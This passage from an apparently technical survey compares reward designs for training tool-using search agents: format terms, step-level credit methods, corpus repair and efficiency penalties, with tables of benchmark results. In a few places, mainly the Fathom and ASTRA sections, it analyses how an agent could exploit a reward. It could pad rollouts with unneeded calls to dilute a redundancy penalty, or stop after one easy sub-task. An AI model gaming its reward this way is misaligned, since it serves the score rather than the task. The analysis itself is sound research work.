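Jayadas and colleagues tested the effect of the floor by training their 0.8-billion-parameter agent on token F1 with and without it. At seed 42, adding the floor raised the share of test rollouts with a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%. The share of answer words that also appeared in the retrieved passages rose from 83.0% to 88.5%.

Exact match accuracy rose by only 0.9 points at seed 42, so most of the additional valid answers there must have been wrong. The average gain over the three seeds was 0.3 points, well within the variation between seeds.

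The floor also made training reward a misleading way to compare the reward designs. At seed 44, the run with the floor reached the highest reward of the three designs, 0.358, against 0.314 for plain F1, but its exact-match rate during training peaked at 20.5%, slightly below the 21.9% for plain F1. At the first measurement, the agents gave exact matches equally often, but the average reward was already 0.113 with the floor and 0.072 without it, because the floor gave 0.1 to wrong answers in valid format.

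### Native and custom syntax

A team can also choose a format that the model already knows, since many instruct models learn a syntax for tool calls before they are trained to search. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared two syntaxes. In Hermes, which is native to Qwen's instruct models, the agent writes the tool's name and parameters in JSON, a strict notation in which one missing bracket can make the whole call unreadable. In the custom syntax, taken from Search-R1, the agent writes only its query, between two search markers.

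They trained each model with Search-R1's outcome reward and measured the average percentage of exact matches on five benchmarks.

| Model | Native syntax (JSON) | Custom markers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.49 | 42.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.20 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Training failed | 45.52 |

The two models with a native JSON syntax scored 7.1 and 5.6 points higher with it than with the simple markers. The base model had no native syntax. The researchers tried three ways of getting it to use JSON, but it could not write the notation reliably and training failed each time. When all three models used the simple markers, the base model scored highest. This may be because it had no earlier format to unlearn, but the experiment did not test that.

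Some of the native syntax's lead may have other causes. The two prompts also describe different tools. The JSON version lets the agent send several queries in one call and choose how many passages to get back, while the marker version takes one query at a time. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also depends heavily on batch size. When the researchers doubled the batch from 32 questions to 64, the model's score with custom markers rose from 39.60 to 44.93, almost equal to its score with the native syntax at the smaller batch size. With three other training methods, the native syntax scored higher in four of six comparisons, and the differences ranged from 6.3 points in its favour to 4.4 points against it.

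Even so, a difference in syntax can affect scores as much as the differences in reward that papers report. If one search agent uses its model's native calls and another uses custom markers, their scores are weak evidence of which reward is better. Jayadas and colleagues avoided the problem by using the native syntax of Qwen3.5 in every run.

### When the term is worth having

The value of a format reward depends mostly on whether the model already knows the format. *STVG-R1* (2026) removed the format reward when training a model to locate events in videos. The training curves with and without it were nearly identical, because the model already knew the required markers.

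An instruct model can still need help with a format that is new to it. In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pass questions about images to other models. Each request must name a valid model and a valid skill in a syntax that the researchers invented. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 1 if the rollout breaks any format rule. With this reward, the system averaged 70.1% on ten benchmarks. Removing the format penalty lowered the average by 13.1 points, while removing the reward for correctness lowered it by 8.8. The format penalty probably mattered more because the other models do much of the work once they receive a readable request.

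Removing the format reward caused smaller or less precisely reported losses in other tool-using agents. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, removing the format term cut the model's accuracy at judging when to call a tool from 80.8% to 75.9%. *MetaForge* (2026) removed three auxiliary terms one at a time from an agent that finds, adapts and builds tools. Removing the format term hurt performance most on nearly all datasets, because the agent wrote more calls that the program could not run. Song and colleagues credit strict format rewards with making R1-Searcher's training more stable.

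Before training, a team can sample some rollouts and count how many the program can parse. If nearly all parse, the model has little to learn from a format term, and a strict check may penalize correct answers for harmless formatting errors. If many fail, switching to the model's native syntax may fix the problem without changing the reward. A base model has no native syntax, and for it the evidence favours simple markers and a small format term.

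A format reward is much less useful to a model that almost never gets the format right, because it can reinforce only valid calls that the model already makes occasionally. Jin, Yoon and colleagues saw something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning, which followed instructions poorly and rarely started a search early in training. Its average score was 34.4% with PPO and 10.0% with GRPO, compared with 43.4% and 42.0% for the ordinary base model. The base model's scores match those from its runs with a format reward, so the reasoning model was probably trained with one too. Such a model needs a simpler syntax or a cold start before a format reward can help much.

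## Whether to pay for good searches along the way

A format reward trains an agent to write searches that run, even if they find nothing useful. The final score rewards useful searches only indirectly, because GRPO gives every search in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a final score doesn't show which searches helped. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* that this problem gets worse as rollouts get longer, because each search depends on the ones before it. A mistake can make a sensible query useless, whether the query comes before or after it. Jin, Yoon and colleagues suggest that the final score may be enough, since a search that retrieves relevant text makes a correct answer more likely.

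A team that wants to reward individual searches must decide how to recognise a good one and which of the agent's tokens should get the credit.

### Four ways to recognise a good search

Jin, Yoon and colleagues added 0.1 to a rollout's reward when the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved passages but the agent still answered wrongly in valid format. On the fragrance question, an agent that retrieves a page containing "McComb, Mississippi" and answers "Kentwood, Louisiana" would get this bonus. Because the bonus is part of the rollout's total reward, GRPO applies it to everything the agent wrote, including wasted searches and the wrong answer.

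Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), the method of Wang, Dai and colleagues, relies on the model's own probabilities. For each point in the rollout, the program calculates how likely the model would be to write the correct answer if it had to answer then. The reward for a search is the rise in the log probability of that answer, averaged over its tokens. Suppose the typical probability of each token in "McComb, Mississippi" is 0.05 before any search, 0.20 after the first, 0.80 after the second and 0.82 after the third. The three searches then earn:

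- ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05) = 1.39 for finding the singer
- ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39 for finding her birthplace
- ln(0.82 ÷ 0.80) = 0.02 for checking where McComb is

A search that makes the correct answer less likely receives a negative reward. IGPO normalises these search rewards across the group, separately from the final scores. Each search then receives its own normalised reward plus a discounted share of all later rewards, so a search that leads to a better one also gets credit.

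In *CIGPO* (2026), which uses the same kind of reward, the total gain averaged 4.06 in rollouts with mostly correct answers and 2.10 in rollouts with wrong but validly formatted answers, though the paper warns that easier questions could explain the difference. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. (2026) take the probabilities from a separate teacher model and design the reward so that it should not change which policy is best. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match was 11.8% higher than with PPO.

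*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state to the usual comparison between whole rollouts. In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent opens the second item on a results page, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another agent on the same page clicks through to the next page and fails. GiGPO groups these three clicks and discounts the final reward for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a reward of 1 for opening the right item, the click on the first item gets 1, the click on the second gets 0.81 and the click on the next page gets 0.

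With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 9% on WebShop and more than 12% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. GiGPO can improve on GRPO only when some states match, and agents in these environments often return to the same page or room. Search agents seldom see exactly the same text twice, so a search version has to group similar states instead of identical ones.

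Tree-GRPO creates matching states by returning to a point inside an existing rollout and having the agent continue from there again. Suppose two branches share the search that found Britney Spears. One then searches for her birthplace and succeeds, while the other repeats the fragrance search and fails. Their advantages within this tree are +1 and −1, which cancel out on the shared search, so the comparison affects only what the agent did after the branches split. Because a tree with few branches gives an unreliable average, Tree-GRPO also adds the ordinary advantage across all rollouts for the question. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to choose which branches to extend.

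### A retrieval bonus that lowered accuracy

Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested their bonus in May 2025 on two base models. The comparison runs already had a reward for exact match and format. The table shows the average exact-match percentage across seven benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 base model | Algorithm | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 | −4.9 |
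| 3 billion | GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 | −1.5 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 | −1.0 |

Only the first change is large, and none of the four runs gained much. When the researchers increased the bonus for the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell further. They suggest the bonus pulled the agent away from search strategies it would otherwise have learned from the final score.

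The test covers one rather crude design. The bonus rewards a failed rollout as a whole and never distinguishes between successful ones. It also narrows the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the bonus raised the reward for a wrong answer in valid format from 0.4 to 0.5, while a correct answer earned 1.

### Four methods under the same conditions

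In May 2026, Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO with Search-R1's outcome-only reward. They rebuilt all four methods in the same code, trained them on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions with up to four searches per question, and tested them on 4,125 questions from five benchmarks. The table shows average exact match. As before, "native" syntax is JSON and "markers" are Search-R1's custom syntax.

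| Model and syntax | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, markers | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, markers | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, markers | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |

Outcome-only training led in three of the five settings, though in two of them by less than a point. It lost only where a model already trained on its own syntax had to use unfamiliar markers. Even there, the result depended on the batch size, since doubling it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with markers moved outcome-only training from third place to first.

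IGPO's results varied the most. It nearly matched the outcome-only reward on Qwen3-8B with native syntax, but trailed it by almost 16 points on the base model, which ended up searching only once per question. Zhao, Ding and colleagues suspect that a base model follows instructions too poorly for its probabilities to show whether a search helped, which would make the reward mostly noise.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of step credit. IGPO scored the final answer by token F1 with a format penalty, while Search-R1 used exact match. The researchers also gave the methods different learning rates to keep training from collapsing. The results therefore compare four complete training setups, and they give little reason to expect that adding step credit will improve an agent by default.

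### How the methods changed searching

Zhao, Ding and colleagues also examined the searches themselves, using the Qwen3-8B agents with native syntax and 2,000 questions with annotated supporting documents. At each step of a trained agent's rollout, they gave the untrained model the same history, asked it for the next query, and compared the documents that the two queries retrieved. Recall measures how many of the supporting documents a query found, and overlap measures how much of what it retrieved had already appeared in earlier searches. The table gives the untrained model's figures in brackets.

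| Method | Searches per question | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2.00 | 37.2% (41.7%) | 4.2% (7.9%) |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6% (40.0%) | 10.5% (7.6%) |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1% (43.6%) | 40.2% (36.0%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8% (42.6%) | 26.5% (8.7%) |

Only GiGPO clearly improved the recall of the agent's queries, and the agent trained with it also searched least. Outcome-only training lowered recall but made the agent more likely to look for something new. Tree-GRPO tripled the overlap between searches. IGPO's overlap was the highest, but the untrained model repeated itself almost as much when it continued from the same histories, so most of IGPO's overlap probably comes from searching for longer, when there is less left to find.

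Better queries did not guarantee better answers. On these questions, the GiGPO agent answered 63.5% correctly and the outcome-only agent 64.0%, despite a 12-point difference in recall. The IGPO agent did best, with 66.1%.

The researchers attribute GiGPO's short rollouts to its discount, which gives more credit to actions near the end. This fits all their other runs with Qwen3-8B, in which GiGPO averaged 1.3 to 1.7 searches. They also argue that IGPO encourages excessive searching because every search can earn a reward, even when the final answer is wrong. But with batches of 64 or more questions, the IGPO agent averaged only about 1.5 searches, which doesn't support this as a general rule.

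### Documents that were not there

All of these methods assume a good search can find the evidence. Many search agents train on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 used. Zhao, Ding and colleagues checked it against the supporting documents for three multi-hop datasets and found that 295,331 of them were missing. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on missing evidence. On these questions, an agent could search perfectly and still fail, or guess correctly from memory and be rewarded for searches that found nothing.

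The researchers added the missing documents and trained every method again. The table shows average exact match for Qwen3-8B when all agents were tested on the repaired collection.

| Method | Trained on original | Trained on repaired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 3.1 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 5.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 2.1 |

Repairing the collection raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Zhao, Ding and colleagues conclude that this mattered more than the choice of method. Among agents trained on the original collection, the best and worst methods were 1.5 points apart, less than any of the gains from the repair. After the repair, that gap grew to 4.9 points, mostly because Tree-GRPO gained so little. The outcome-only reward rose from third place to first, so a study using the original collection could have reached a different conclusion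 about which method is best.

When the researchers instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of collection changed scores by about a point or less. IGPO then came first with both collections, by 0.8 points with one and 1.8 with the other. The outcome-only lead on Qwen3-8B therefore depends partly on the training questions.

The search engine also matters. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained and tested a 7-billion-parameter agent with different engines over the same copy of Wikipedia. The agent averaged 43.0% with an engine that compares the meaning of queries and passages and looks up the closest passages exactly, 37.9% when that engine used a faster, approximate lookup, and 35.2% with keyword matching. When given random passages, the agent averaged 24.1% and soon learned not to search.

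### Credit for finding annotated evidence

The strongest controlled evidence for step rewards comes from *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026). They built 14,000 training questions from known facts and recorded which Wikipedia passages supported each fact, so they could check what a search had found without relying on the final answer. They also made sure that every supporting passage was in the collection.

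One of their examples asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent needs three facts:

1. The monarch was Naratheinkha.
2. His father was Narathu.
3. Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty.

The agent's first search returned passages that supported the first and third facts, but not the second. Plain coverage counts every supported fact, so the search earned 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A stricter version counts a fact only when the agent has also found the facts it depends on. The third fact, the dynasty, did not count yet because nothing connected Narathu to the monarch, so the search earned 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. A later search that found the missing link would earn 0.33 under plain coverage and 0.67 under the stricter version, because the third fact would then count too. Finding the same evidence again earns nothing under either version.

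Huang, Hou and colleagues also tested answer match, which gives a reward once, when the reference answer first appears in a retrieved document. It needs no annotations and resembles the check that Jin, Yoon and colleagues had used.

Each signal was used in two ways. The first method added a quarter of the retrieval score to the rollout's token F1, so GRPO spread the credit over the whole rollout. The second left the F1 advantage unchanged and added credit only to the tokens of the query that earned it. It compared each search with searches at the same step in the other rollouts for that question. For example, if the first search earns 0.67 in one rollout and 0 in the other four, the normalised scores are +1.79 and −0.45. The method then halved these scores, adjusted them for the length of the tool call, and added them to the advantage of the query's tokens.

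Qwen3-4B was trained with five rollouts per question and tested on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. With token F1 as the only reward, it reached an average F1 of 51.25%.

| Signal | Added to the total | Placed on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64% | 54.34% |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82% | 52.96% |
| Answer match | 52.66% | 53.51% |

Every version beat the baseline. Placing the coverage signal on the search gained the most: 3.1 points overall, with 4.8 on multi-hop questions and 1.2 on single-hop ones. The stricter coverage signal gained almost nothing from better placement, so a stricter definition of progress was not more useful.

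### Shuffled credit and tied groups

The researchers ran two more tests to examine why the placement helped. In the first, they shuffled the credit between rollouts at the same search step, so the amount of credit stayed the same but a query could receive credit that another query had earned. In the second, they applied the credit only to groups with tied F1 scores, or only to groups with mixed scores.

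| Credit placed on searches | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| In all groups | 54.34% | 53.51% |
| In all groups, shuffled | 52.22% | 50.39% |
| Only in mixed groups | 54.02% | 52.07% |
| Only in tied groups | 52.07% | 51.32% |
| None | 51.25% | 51.25% |

Shuffling removed about two-thirds of the gain from coverage and pushed answer match below the baseline. The agent therefore seems to benefit from learning which query found the evidence, not just from extra credit on its queries.

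Coverage kept nearly all of its benefit when it applied only to groups with mixed final scores, and lost most of it when it applied only to tied groups. This is surprising because Wang, Dai and colleagues argue for step rewards partly because they provide a signal when all final scores are the same. The benefit may have shrunk in tied groups because rollouts with tied answers often found the same evidence too. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 332 had tied F1 scores, but coverage with dependencies differed between rollouts in only 63 of those, so restricting the credit to tied groups also removed much of it.

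On 1,200 held-out questions, the coverage reward increased the average share of supported facts from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, they answered about equally well. The agent trained with the coverage reward seems to have learned to find more evidence, but not to use it better.

An agent can also receive a coverage reward for finding evidence it no longer needs. In one example, the question was where a certain historian had been a professor since 1966. The coverage-trained agent found the answer, Caltech, with its first search, then ran a second search that found another annotated passage and raised its coverage from 0.5 to 1.

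The study's main weakness is that it reports no repeated training runs. In experiments by Jayadas and colleagues, three runs of a smaller model with the same F1 reward differed by up to 3.5 points, more than the largest gain in this study. The consistent pattern across signals makes pure chance less likely, but the smaller differences in the tables could easily be noise. The researchers also used the seven benchmarks to guide decisions during development, which may have favoured the methods they kept.

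### Learning to search before learning to answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, use the two kinds of reward at different times. They first studied a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with exact match as its only reward. In 23.4% of its rollouts, the agent repeated a query, wrote an invalid search or did not search at all. It retrieved the answer in 43.2% of these rollouts, compared with 64.5% of the others, although harder questions may account for some of that difference.

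The DeSA method trains an agent in two stages. In the first, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer and 0 if not, regardless of the agent's final answer. In the second, the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches a reference answer. Because each stage uses a single binary reward, designers don't have to decide how many points a good search is worth compared with a correct answer.

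| 3-billion-parameter instruct model | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Exact match only | 33.6% |
| Both rewards at once, equally weighted | 35.0% |
| DeSA | 36.3% |
| DeSA, with a first-stage penalty for poor searches | 34.7% |

About half of DeSA's gain came from rewarding retrieval at all, and the rest from doing so in a separate stage. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.6% to 41.8%. In the smaller model, the share of poor rollouts fell from 23.4% with exact match alone to 14.6% after DeSA's first stage and 7.0% after the second, so training on exact match kept improving the agent's searching once it had a better starting point. The direct penalty for repeated and invalid queries made behaviour more stable but lowered accuracy, perhaps because it discouraged the agent from searching widely.

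DeSA's first stage has to end before answer accuracy collapses. After about 50 steps, retrieval kept improving but exact match suddenly fell, because the reward didn't require the agent to answer. Agents that moved to the second stage after this collapse took much longer to recover. A team using DeSA therefore needs to monitor answer accuracy even during the first stage, when it isn't rewarded.

### Distance from the answer

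*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores searches by how close they bring the agent to the answer. For each training question, the method uses a graph that links the relevant people, places and things. An item is worth 1 if it is the answer, 0.5 if it is one link away, 0.25 if two links away, and so on. The agent earns this credit when it first retrieves an item and again when it first mentions the item in its reasoning. On the fragrance question, finding Britney Spears would earn 0.5 and finding McComb would earn 1.

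Their algorithm, Step Advantage Policy Optimization (SAPO), compares the steps within a rollout and gives each a score s between −1 and 1. The advantage of a step is then:

A + 0.5 × |A| × s

Here A is the rollout's ordinary advantage from its final result. In a successful rollout with an advantage of +2, the best step gets +3 and the worst gets +1. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.5, the best step gets −0.25 and the worst gets −0.75. A good search in a failed rollout therefore loses less probability than a bad one, but its advantage under SAPO is still negative. In a tied group A is 0, so the step scores have no effect.

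Liu, Feng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 questions with graphs, after a cold start. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four web research tests.

| Test | 8 billion, GRPO | 8 billion, SAPO | 30 billion, GRPO | 30 billion, SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4.3 | 4.9 | 14.9 | 42.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 19.7 | 22.2 | 33.2 | 45.7 |
| xbench-DS | 20.0 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
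| GAIA | 51.5 | 52.4 | 62.1 | 70.9 |

The gains at 8 billion parameters are small. On GAIA, the difference is one question out of the 103 tested. The larger model gained much more, including 28 points on BrowseComp. This is one of the few results for a larger search agent, and it suggests that step credit may help more capable models more. But the BrowseComp gain is so much larger than any other in this area that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

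SAPO added about 1% to the time of each training step. ARPO, which samples extra branches, took 24% longer than GRPO and scored lower on all four tests with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The graphs have to be accurate. When the researchers damaged 30% of the graph data, the smaller model's score on BrowseComp-ZH fell to between 17.9% and 19.0%, depending on the kind of damage, which is below the 19.7% it reached without step credit. Removing the credit for either retrieving or mentioning items also lowered the model's score on that test below GRPO's.

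### Why the results differ

The studies with the clearest gains used more information about each question. Huang, Hou and colleagues knew which passages supported each fact, and Liu, Feng and colleagues knew how each item related to the answer. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO only redistribute the final score, while IGPO uses the model's estimate of whether it is making progress. But annotations are not essential, because answer match also helped in the October study when the credit went to the right search.

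Where the credit was placed may explain part of the conflict between that study and the one from May 2025. Both gave credit when retrieved text contained the answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues added it to the total reward, and only for failed rollouts. Huang, Hou and colleagues gained 1.4 points when they added it to the total for all rollouts, and 2.3 when they assigned it to the search itself. The document collection may matter too. Jin, Yoon and colleagues used the incomplete Wikipedia copy, so a good query could not always receive the bonus, while Huang, Hou and colleagues made sure the evidence was available.

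The starting model also matters. IGPO's results show that a signal based on a model's probabilities can work well in one model and fail in another of similar size. The May 2025 test used only base models, while the October study and DeSA used instruct models, which may have been better at turning good evidence into a correct answer.

The baselines also differ. Huang, Hou and colleagues added step credit to token F1, while DeSA's baseline was exact match, so it is unclear how much of the October gain would remain with a binary reward. Step credit might help more with a binary reward, because exact match provides less information, or it might overwhelm a final score that is nearly always zero.

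Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per condition, and the differences are often only 1 to 3 points. Changing the batch size moved one outcome-only score by more than 5 points. A team choosing between these methods would do well to check first that its documents contain the answers and that its search engine can find them. If it then adds step credit, scoring individual searches by answer match is easy to test because it needs only the reference answers the team already has.

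## Whether agents can make fewer tool calls without losing accuracy

An agent rewarded for good searches can still make useless ones. Each tool call takes time and often money. Its result also stays in the model's context, so a useless call early in a rollout adds computation to every later step. Some designers therefore add an efficiency term, which lowers the reward when the agent makes more calls than it needs. Whether a team needs this term depends on how agents behave without it, and the evidence on that conflicts.

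### Calls can rise or fall without an efficiency term

According to *Fathom-DeepResearch*, an agent rewarded only for a correct final answer improves at first and then starts to repeat identical tool calls. Tool use rises sharply while the training reward and validation score fall. This looks more like unstable training than reward hacking, which is the paper's term for it, because repeated calls earn nothing extra under a correctness reward and the reward falls instead of rising.

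The paper's source for the claim is *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025), which trained three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to do web research. It gave no reward for intermediate steps and treated degenerate tool calling as a problem with how the algorithm weights long rollouts. The loss counts each step separately and gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so a 20-step rollout would carry five times the weight of a 4-step one. *SFR-DeepResearch* therefore divides the advantage by the number of steps. If the advantage is +2, each step gets 0.5 in the 4-step rollout and 0.1 in the 20-step one, so the two rollouts carry equal weight.

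Nguyen and colleagues credit this change, which requires no efficiency term, with preventing degenerate tool calls. Their work supports the observation that tool calls can become excessive, but it doesn't show that the reward is the cause.

An experiment in *Fathom-DeepResearch* also suggests that the training algorithm affects how many calls an agent makes. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same reward, 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for valid format. With GRPO, the agent used about 9,000 tokens per question and scored 33.8% on WebWalker, a test of navigating websites. With a modified GRPO that drops mastered questions, strengthens the updates from groups of attempts with mixed results and replays old successes, it used about 5,000 tokens and scored 39.0%. The paper attributes GRPO's longer rollouts to redundant calls, so the modified algorithm apparently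 removed many of them.

Jayadas and colleagues saw tool calls fall without any efficiency term in the reward. In their longest runs, at seed 44, the 0.8-billion-parameter agent trained on plain token F1 went from 6.6 calls per question to 3.4, and from 6,435 tokens to 3,694. The agent trained on exact match also made fewer calls for a while, but then went back up to 6.2 calls and 6,031 tokens, almost where it had started.

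They suspect that their token cap acts as a hidden length penalty. This could explain the difference, since a finished rollout earns a reward more often under token F1 than under exact match. By the end of training, the share of truncated rollouts had fallen to about 1% at every seed with both F1 rewards, but was still 10% to 36% with exact match. However, the call counts come from only one seed.

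Making fewer calls did not itself improve the answers. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that made more calls tended to have higher exact-match scores. The F1 agent came to make fewer calls and answer more accurately than the untrained model, but its checkpoints with fewer calls did not tend to be more accurate.

A correctness reward can increase or decrease the number of tool calls. Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter base model learned to search more often during training. The 0.8-billion-parameter agent initially averaged 6.6 calls on questions that need two to four facts, so it had more room to cut. The model's initial behavior, the token limit and the algorithm may all matter as much as the lack of an efficiency term in the reward.

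### OTC compares each rollout with the shortest success

The best-known efficiency reward is OTC (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* It multiplies the correctness score by an efficiency factor, so a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the agent made. In the GRPO version, the factor depends on m, the number of calls in the rollout, and n, the fewest calls in any correct rollout for the same question. When n is at least 1, and leaving out a constant scale, the reward is:

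reward = correctness × sin(π × m ÷ (m + n))

If the shortest correct rollout for the fragrance question used two searches, a correct rollout with two searches earns 1, one with three earns 0.95, and one with nine earns 0.54. The penalty for one extra search to check where McComb is would be small.

The standard changes as the agent changes. If one rollout correctly guesses "McComb, Mississippi" without searching, n becomes 0, the guess gets the full reward, and every correct rollout that searched gets less. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of standard and also lowers it whenever the agent succeeds with fewer calls later in training.

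Wang, Qian and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy, and up to 215.4% higher "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per call. The second figure adds little to the first, because cutting calls by 68.3% at the same accuracy multiplies correct answers per call by 1 ÷ 0.317, or about 3.15, an increase of 215%.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *AdaTIR* (2026) tested OTC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could make at most one tool call per question, and found that OTC consistently lost accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. The paper's own method, which takes question difficulty into account, made 44.4% fewer calls than the baseline on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and scored 6.6 points higher, a gain of about two of the contest's 30 questions. Because of the one-call limit, the test measures only how well an agent decides whether to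 use a tool at all, and gives little evidence about cutting a long series of searches.

### Fathom discounts repetition

*Fathom-DeepResearch* penalizes redundant calls instead of all calls. A language model labels each search as new or redundant, and each visit to a web page as exploration, verification or redundant. The agent may verify each claim once without penalty. If the final answer is correct, the reward is:

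0.1 × format + max(1 − share of redundant calls, 0.5)

If the answer is wrong, the agent can still earn credit for exploring:

0.1 × format + 0.2 × min(1, S ÷ 8) + 0.2 × min(1, Q ÷ 16)

S is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and Q is the same difference for page visits. Format is 1 if the format is valid and 0 if not.

The paper says these numbers ensure that a wrong rollout never earns more than a correct one, and the arithmetic supports this. A wrong rollout can earn at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. A correct rollout earns at least 0.5, even with invalid format and mostly redundant calls. The two can tie only if the correct rollout has invalid format, because a correct rollout with valid format earns at least 0.6.

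The discount has two weaknesses. Once half the calls are redundant, further repetition doesn't lower the reward for a correct rollout. And because the discount depends on the share of redundant calls, an agent can reduce the discount by adding calls that don't count as redundant. A correct rollout with two useful calls and two redundant ones gets a reward of 0.5 before the format bonus. If the agent also visits four new pages it doesn't need, the redundant share falls from one half to one quarter and the reward rises to 0.75.

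In practice, this reward made rollouts longer. The researchers continued training the same 4-billion-parameter agent with either the earlier reward or the new one.

| Reward | FRAMES | WebWalker | SimpleQA | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 58.2% | 43.2% | 88.2% | 5,500 |
| With discount and exploration credit | 64.8% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 14,500 |

Accuracy rose by nearly seven points on each of the first two tests, but the agent used 2.6 times as many tokens. The developers partly intended this, since they wanted an agent that could make more than 20 useful calls. The experiment didn't test the discount for repetition separately from the credit for exploration, so it can't show whether the discount alone would reduce the number of calls. It does show that reducing repetition is a different goal from reducing token use.

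### ASTRA balances completion against calls

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, divide each training task into sub-tasks with known answers. If the agent solves s of n sub-tasks in c calls, its recall is s ÷ n and its precision is s ÷ c. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, the same calculation as token F1, and it simplifies to:

reward = 2s ÷ (n + c)

The table applies this to a task with four sub-tasks.

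| Sub-tasks solved | Calls | Recall | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Under this reward, an agent that solves three of four sub-tasks in six calls earns more than one that solves all four in twelve, and an agent that stops halfway after two calls earns even more. Unlike OTC and the reward in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, this reward does not guarantee that a complete rollout earns more than an incomplete one.

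Under this formula, solving one more sub-task raises the reward only if it takes fewer than 2 ÷ (current reward) calls. An agent that has solved three sub-tasks in six calls has a reward of 0.6, so its limit is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 calls. If it solves the fourth sub-task in three calls, the reward rises to 0.62 (8 ÷ 13), but if it needs four, the reward falls to 0.57 (8 ÷ 14).

This is less of a problem in the environments that Tian and colleagues built, where a program writes tools that return the answers to the sub-tasks. An agent that picks the right tool and parameters needs roughly one call per sub-task, so extra calls are usually mistakes. On the open web, a hard sub-task may take several sensible queries, and the same formula would encourage the agent to skip the sub-task.

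Tian and colleagues tested each half of the reward by training on recall alone and on precision alone. Recall alone did not penalize extra calls, so the number of turns rose sharply and training collapsed. With precision alone, an agent could get the maximum reward by solving one easy sub-task in one call and stopping. The number of turns dropped sharply, the agent became too cautious for tasks with several steps, and training collapsed later on. Only the combined reward kept training stable.

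The recall-only run is some evidence that agents overuse tools when the reward doesn't penalize calls. But recall rewards each solved sub-task, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have behaved with a single score for the whole task.

The combined reward kept the number of steps about the same while accuracy rose. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the 14-billion-parameter model took 3.1 steps per sub-task before reinforcement learning and 3.2 after, and its score rose from 48.5% to 58.1%. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 3.1 steps and improved from 52.1% to 64.3%. The precision term seems to have prevented overuse of tools without reducing the number of steps the agents took.

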